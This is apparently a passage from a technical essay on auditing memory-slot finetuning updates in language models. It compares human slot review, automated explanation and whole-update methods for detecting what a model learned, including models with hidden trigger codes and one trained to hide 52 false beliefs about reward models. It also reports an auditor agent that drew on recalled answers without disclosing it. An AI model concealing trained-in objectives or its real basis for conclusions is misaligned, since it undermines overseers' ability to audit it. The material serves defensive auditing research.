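Restoring and copying values can show that a group of slots produces an answer, and on which prompts. Someone still has to write down what the model learned, in a form that another person can check. A reviewer can do this for 25 slots in a morning. Larger updates require faster methods, such as reading the slots in groups, having a language model write the explanations, or describing the whole update without examining individual slots.

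### What a reviewer works from

The reviewer should receive one sheet for each slot or group of slots:

| Evidence | What the sheet shows |
|---|---|
| Size of the change | the length of the value difference relative to the old value vector |
| Word list | the tokens that the difference raises and lowers most, the gate behind the list, and lists for a few unchanged slots under the same gate |
| Trigger examples | strong, medium and weak reads, with the kind of text they come from |
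| Old use | the words that the old value vector raised, and unrelated texts that retrieve the slot |
| Test results | the model's answers with the old values restored, and with only these slots updated |

The engineer who prepares the evidence sheet should leave out about half of the trigger examples and test prompts and use them later to score the explanation. The engineer should also withhold the training texts until the reviewer has finished, because a reviewer who has read them can describe the update accurately without learning anything from the slots.

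An explanation of a changed set should be falsifiable. It should state when the model reads the slots, what they change, and where they should have no effect. For example, "The model reads these 12 slots at the end of questions about the cat in *Rising Damp*. Their new values make 'Vienna' the most likely answer. They do not make it more likely on questions about the landlord." A few new prompts are enough to test each of these claims. "These slots are about British television" is a poor explanation because almost any result would fit it.

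To score the explanation, the engineer gives it to a second person along with 20 held-back prompts and asks them to predict on which prompts the new values raise "Vienna". If this person gets at least 15 right, the explanation has probably helped, because someone flipping a coin would do that well only 2% of the time. But if the engineer scores 500 slots this way, about ten worthless explanations could pass by luck.

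### How long the reading takes

The table assumes that the reviewer spends five minutes on each slot.

| Slots | Time | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 2 hours | the smallest training budget that taught the model certain single facts |
| 174 | about 14.5 hours | a core set in the usual range |
| 500 | about 42 hours | the budget that Lin and colleagues used for one fact |
| 10,000 | about 833 hours | their budget for one passage of a document |

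The last figure is 21 working weeks for a single passage, and their document experiment had 1,824 passages. Five minutes is also optimistic, since the annotators in Geva and colleagues' study took 8.5 minutes for a word list alone.

If many slots moved in a few shared directions, the reviewer can read each direction once instead of reading every slot. Suppose 460 of 500 changed slots fall into 12 groups and the other 40 fit none. At five minutes per direction or slot, reading each group's shared direction and five of its members takes six hours for all the groups, and reading the 40 remaining slots takes another three hours and 20 minutes. The total is a little over nine hours, compared with about 42 hours for reading all 500 slots.

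Grouping slots saves work because the reviewer leaves most of them unread, but the reviewer can then miss exceptions within a group. If four slots in a group of 40 also store something else, a random sample of five slots misses all four 57% of the time. The reviewer would have to read 21 of the 40 to bring this risk below 5%.

Grouping by direction also ignores when the model reads a slot, so a group labelled "raises 'jazz'" could mix slots that store a dislike with slots that store a preference. The reviewer should therefore split each group again by its trigger examples.

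One way to test whether a group belongs together is to keep only the part of each value difference that lies along the shared direction, then repeat the keep-only test. If the answer becomes less likely, the discarded parts matter and someone has to read them.

The other is to exchange members of the group. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this with attention heads in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, where a high score means heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and groupings by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21. Groupings by a language model averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, depending on the task and method.

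An inspector can swap the value differences of two slots in the same way. This tests only what the slots contribute, since two slots with equal differences would pass the test even if the model read them on opposite kinds of text.

### Letting a language model write the explanation

Automated description usually has three steps. First, a language model receives evidence about a unit, typically its trigger examples, and writes a short explanation. A model given only this explanation then predicts which new texts will activate the unit. The last step is to score how well the predictions match the recorded activity.

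This line of work began in 2023, when Bills and colleagues published explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these explanations against two stricter standards. The first requires the neuron to be active on all texts that refer to the stated concept and on no others. The second requires the neuron to have a causal role in how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect of the kind claimed. Today's models write better explanations than GPT-4 did, but a score for how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activity still doesn't measure the neuron's causal effect.

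Interpreting the scores also requires a baseline. Ye and colleagues studied units other than memory slots in the middle layers of two models. They had a language model describe these units and predict their activity on held-out texts. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Units described | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Dense neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 |
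| Dense neurons, ten strongest per token | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dense neurons in an untrained model | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The last row is the most important for a reviewer. It shows that descriptions of neurons in an untrained model still score about two thirds. A score of 0.77 is therefore much weaker evidence about a slot than it seems. Ye and colleagues report an uncertainty of roughly ±0.25 for each score, which is larger than any difference in the table.

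Their human ratings were also close. One of the researchers found a clear pattern in 15 of 50 sparse-autoencoder features, about as many as in either kind of dense neuron. So training an extra network to split up the activations didn't make the units much easier to read. A sparse autoencoder may even add features of its own, since the transcoder, a closely related network, seems to do so. Ye and colleagues compared transcoder features with the original layer's neurons and found that 66% of the features had no similar neuron.

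In a separate test, they changed units to alter one attribute of an entity, such as the capital of Japan. The intended attribute changed in about 1% of cases or fewer, for both dense neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. A language model may therefore be able to describe when a unit is active even though changing the unit gives almost no control over the answer.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains part of this gap by distinguishing two roles of sparse-autoencoder features. A feature's input score measures how well its vocabulary projection matches the tokens that activate it, and its output score measures how much the projected tokens rise when the feature is amplified. Few features scored high on both. One feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a feature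 at layer 22 made the model write about hair, although the feature was active on other tokens.

Input scores were high in the first half of the network, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. Lin and colleagues' memory layer is in this middle range. If slots behave like these features, neither trigger examples nor word lists will be fully reliable there, and the reviewer will have to depend more on test results.

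The language model should be given evidence of both what activates a slot and how the slot affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares descriptions based on the texts that most strongly activate a feature with two methods based on the feature's effect on the output. Combining all three gave the best results, both for predicting what activates a feature and for predicting its effect. The descriptions based on effects were often more abstract, and in some cases combining the two kinds of description suggested a meaning that neither had alone. A description of a memory slot should likewise get two scores, one for how well it predicts when the slot is read and one for how well it predicts which answers change.

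### Describing the update without opening the slots

Three recent methods are meant to describe what finetuning taught a model without interpreting individual units. Their developers compared them, where possible, with an auditor that can only send prompts to the model.

| | Diff Interpretation Tuning | Activation differences | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the updated weights, and many practice updates with known content | the hidden states of both models | the token scores of both models |
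| Main test | 100 hidden topics and 100 news stories | 33 finetuned models | one model with 52 hidden biases |
| Result | 4.1–4.8 out of 5 on topics, 4.2–4.6 on news | broad subject found in 91%, most details in 30% | words related to at least a third of the biases |
| Auditor that only sends prompts | 1.4–2.1 on topics, 2.0–4.1 on news | broad subject in 39%, most details in 1% | no success rate reported |
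| Important failure | found none of the hidden triggers | failed when half the training text was unrelated | finds words without the rule that connects them |

#### Training a model to describe its own update

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of LoRA updates with known content on the same base model. They then trained one more LoRA adapter, which an engineer can add to an updated model before asking what the model was trained on. The model should then answer correctly. They call this method Diff Interpretation Tuning.

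In the main test, Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 updates and tested it on 100 others. Each update made the model mention a certain topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a secret code. An auditor that used 20 ordinary questions did poorly because the questions didn't include the code. When given the code, the same auditor scored 4.6 to 4.7, about as well as the adapter. The adapter's advantage is therefore that it can be used without knowing which prompts to try.

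The news test supports this. Each update in that test came from 100 stories about one event, and the adapter had to supply the headline. The adapter scored 4.22 on one model and 4.56 on the other. An auditor that only asked for a short news story, using the exact prompt from training, scored 3.65 and 4.11.

The adapter works only on the kind of update it was trained on. One trained on topics scored about as badly on news as a plain question did, and one trained on news did as badly on topics. On updates that changed all the weights, the average score fell to 2.75 in one model but stayed at 4.58 in another. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, none got a code right in 100 attempts on any of five models.

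Training all 4,660 practice updates on a 4-billion-parameter model would cost only about $75 at the prices Goel and colleagues give, excluding the cost of writing the texts. With only 582 practice updates, the average score was already 4.49.

#### Comparing the two models on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of the finetuned model. They averaged the difference in the middle layer over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and turned it into a list of words. When they scaled up the difference and added it to the finetuned model's hidden states, the model wrote text similar to its training data.

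The researchers gave these results to an agent, a language model (here GPT-5) that can plan and run its own tests. It could also send five prompts to both models. Of the 33 finetuned models, 20 had learned false facts, and the others had learned bad advice, a word-guessing game or a fondness for cats. The agent identified the broad subject of the finetuning in 91% of the 33 models, and in 82% without sending any prompts. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the hidden states identified it in 39%.

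Identifying the subject is too easy a test when the goal is to learn which fact an update taught. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the agent succeeded if it identified baking as the subject. It reached one of the two highest grades, which require specific details, for only 30% of the models.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) requires only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it records the 100 tokens whose scores finetuning raised most, then lists the tokens recorded most often. About 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each are enough. On a model trained on false facts about baking, the list contained more relevant words than the activation method found, for every share of unrelated text that Kocher and colleagues mixed into the training data. GPT-5 also did better with this list.

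Kocher and colleagues' hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models (which score a language model's answers during training) score highly. It was then trained to hide them. The list of words included "chocolate", which matches the claim that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Kocher and colleagues could make this match because they had all 52 claims. An auditor without them would have a useful clue but would still need to work out the claim.

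A second version of the method sorts the tokens into groups that rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, it separated baking words from programming words. It also produced a group of word fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

### Why a small slot update may escape these methods

All three methods rely on the update affecting unrelated text, but sparse memory finetuning is designed to avoid such effects, so there might be little for them to find. As a rough calculation, suppose an update changes 500 slots and the model reads each of them once per two million tokens of ordinary text. It would then read a changed slot about once every 4,000 tokens. That is about 12 reads in the 50,000 positions that Minder and colleagues average over, and about seven in the 30,000 positions of a typical Diff Mining run.

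Diff Interpretation Tuning has the same problem. If the question "What topic were you trained on?" retrieves no changed slot, the update doesn't affect the answer. The adapter would have to redirect the model's queries to the changed slots, but the same adapter is used for every update, whichever slots changed. An auditor that only sends prompts also can't detect the update until one of its prompts happens to retrieve a changed slot.

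This argument is based on the design, since none of the three studies includes a model with a memory layer. It applies best to small updates. An update that teaches a thousand facts may change more than a third of the table, and the model would then read some of the changed slots when processing most texts. But a thousand unrelated facts have no common subject, so the activation method might still reveal little.

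Slot-level reading can help here because the inspector already knows exactly which slots changed. The inspector can use the read log to choose texts that retrieve these slots, then run Diff Mining on those texts instead of random ones. Kocher and colleagues found that the choice of text matters even for dense models. A claim about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when they used Spanish or multilingual text, and a claim about writing probabilities as odds showed up only when they used mathematics problems.

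The read log may also help with hidden triggers. If an update makes the model respond to a secret code, training probably changes slots that the model reads at or soon after the code. The inspector would still need texts that contain the code, or a search for inputs that retrieve those slots. Unlike the three methods, slot-level reading can also identify which part of the table to restore if the update turns out to be harmful.

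These studies do not measure whether any of this improves an audit. An engineer could test it by teaching a memory model 100 facts, one per update, with each update starting from the same table. One language model would then try to identify each fact under three conditions: with prompts only, with Diff Mining results, and with slot sheets. It should get the same number of prompts and the same amount of time in each condition. With 100 updates, each success rate would have a standard error of at most five percentage points, small enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 39% and 91%.

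### Where automated auditors go wrong

A language model used as an auditor may be able to recall the answer before it sees any evidence. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what parts of small language models do, and compared its conclusions with six published analyses. The agent seemed to do about as well as the human experts. But when they asked Claude about one of the analyses without giving it any data, it listed the attention heads involved and what each one did. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of that analysis. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments.

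One test of whether the agent used its evidence at all mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. So the evidence mattered, but the steady accuracy before that point could reflect memory or an ability to ignore noise.

The problem is worse for an update that teaches TriviaQA facts. A language model given *Rising Damp* and "cat" in the trigger examples may be able to supply "Vienna" without using the word list. The engineer can check this by teaching the memory model that the cat is called "Oslo". If the explanation still gives "Vienna", the name came from the language model's training. For an update that already exists, the engineer can combine its trigger examples with the word list of an unrelated slot and see whether the explanation changes.

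Agreement with a human expert is also an unreliable test. One published analysis had described an attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The agent that designed its own experiments made 14 tool calls per component on average, but scored about the same as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

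Wrong explanations can also be fluent and specific. In one news example from Goel and colleagues, officials had moved money from libraries to road repairs, but the adapter's answer was that they had delayed the repairs. The judge, another language model, gave this answer three out of five for having a similar theme. In another, the adapter described a campaign to remove armed officers from schools as a campaign to remove school uniforms. Someone who needs to know which fact the model learned should count only the answers with the highest score, which made up 46% of answers for one model and 66% for the other.

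Diff Mining produces false leads of a different kind. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more ordinary web text into the training data, the list often filled with pornographic words. They suspect that earlier training had suppressed these words and that the web text brought them back. A reviewer who saw only the list could badly misjudge the purpose of the update.

Finally, an auditor may have been shown to work only on updates that are unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues think the traces they found come from overfitting. All the training texts shared a subject, so the model could lower its loss by always favouring that subject. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten on the subject weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left almost no trace.

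A batch of 64 paraphrases of one fact is even narrower than most of those training sets, so it may produce unusually clear word lists in the slots it changes. An auditor that does well on such updates still needs to be tested on mixed ones.

### When to accept an explanation

We suggest the following grounds for a decision:

| Decision | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Accept the explanation | It lets a second person predict the held-back prompts, while an explanation written from another slot's evidence does not. The restore and keep-only tests also agree with it. |
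| Ask for more tests | It predicts when the model reads the slots but not how the answers change, or two reviewers name different facts, or much of the effect remains after the explained slots are restored. |
| Declare the update unreadable | The agreed time has run out and no explanation does better than the one from another slot's evidence, although restoring the changed set still alters the model's answers. |

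Anyone who accepts an explanation should also report its coverage. The coverage needed depends on how the model is used. Coverage of 75% may be acceptable for an update that corrects the name of a television cat, but if an update changes the dose of a medicine, someone should look at the remaining 25%.

A list of meaningless words doesn't show whether an update is harmful. The engineers can remove the update exactly by copying back the old table. They can also repeat the training one fact at a time and save the table after each step, so that the reviewer has smaller sets to explain. If they keep the update as it is, they have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour, and the report should record that nobody could explain the slots.

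The reviewer should agree on the time limit before starting and use new held-back prompts for each new explanation. If worthless explanations pass the 20-prompt test 2% of the time, a reviewer who tries 34 of them has about an even chance of seeing at least one pass.
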